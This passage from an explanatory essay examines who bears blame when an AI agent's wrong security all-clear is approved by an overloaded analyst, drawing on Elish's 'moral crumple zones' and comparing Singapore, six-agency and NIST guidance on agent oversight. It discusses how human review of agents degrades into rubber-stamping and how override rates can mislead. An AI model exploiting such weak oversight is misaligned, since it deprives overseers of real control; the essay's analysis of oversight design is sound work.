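In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some operators of automated systems to the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest to the system takes the blame for it, even though they could barely control it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

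One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which many people blamed the operators. A light in the control room had misled them by showing that a valve had received the signal to close, when the valve was stuck open.

The marketplace's analyst was in a similar position. With 400 approvals to get through in a shift, they had little more than a minute for each. They had not chosen the agent or the threshold, could not see from the agent's report that the database log was missing, and may not have known about the new model. Judging by the Microsoft trial, an ordinarily careful person could easily have approved this wrong all-clear too.

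People can also use Elish's idea to excuse analysts who are at fault. An analyst who had 20 minutes, the full record and the authority to reopen the case, but approved it without reading it, made a real mistake. One way to tell whether the analyst or the working conditions were at fault is to give the same case to several colleagues under the same conditions. If half of them approve it, disciplining one analyst will not make another miss less likely.

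Singapore's updated framework suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, according to Baker McKenzie. Response times are informative because a reviewer who takes four seconds has not read the record. The override rate is much harder to interpret. In the SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, a perfect reviewer would overturn only about four closures a day even if the agent closed 40% of attack alerts. A rate close to zero could therefore mean that the agent is good, that the reviewers are not looking, or that attacks are rare. Managers should not use the override rate to judge an analyst without planted attacks for comparison.

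People can be responsible for the terms on which they delegate a decision, so someone may still be responsible when the analyst could not control the verdict and neither the vendor nor the CISO saw the alert. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes agents as acting within goals, constraints and permissions that humans set. Similarly, a manager who gives one analyst 400 approvals a day chooses conditions in which some attacks will get through, even without choosing which ones.

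This reply works best when the manager knew the miss rate and could have changed the workload. If the vendor never measured misses on login alerts, or hid a poor result, it bears more of the responsibility. A CISO can also become a crumple zone, taking the blame for staffing limits the board set. If the CISO asked for more analysts and the board refused, a written record of the request would show this.

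### Where official guidance agrees

Singapore's framework and the joint guidance from six agencies in five countries deal with agents directly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets voluntary technical standards, and its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework covers AI in general. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, mentions a NIST initiative on standards for agents.

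| | Singapore | Six cyber agencies | NIST's 2023 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the system | The organisation that deploys the agent and the people who oversee it | Whoever the organisation's policy names | Executives, for decisions about AI risk |
| Suppliers | Contracts should divide the duties | Separate advice for developers, vendors and operators | Organisations should have policies for risks from third parties |
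| Agent identity | Its own, tied where needed to a person, department or supervising agent | Its own, with its own cryptographic keys | No specific rules for agents |
| Human approval | For high-stakes or irreversible actions, with audits of the approvals | For high-impact actions, at points that people choose | People's roles in oversight should be defined |

All three say an organisation should assign responsibility before something goes wrong, and none treats the agent itself as responsible. They are not binding, but a regulator or court might use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Crowell & Moring advise companies to keep records of how they reduced their risks, which would help in such a case.

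The texts differ most on how much to delegate to agents. The six agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks, while IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale and focuses on keeping the remaining oversight effective.

None of them sets an acceptable miss rate or explains how to divide a loss when the customer, the vendor and the developer all contributed. They also leave a company free to assign responsibility badly. The agencies ask organisations to "clearly assign responsibility and accountability for errors" but do not say that the person named must have had any control over those errors. A company could follow that advice by making analysts answerable for every verdict they approve, while giving each analyst 400 verdicts a day to review.
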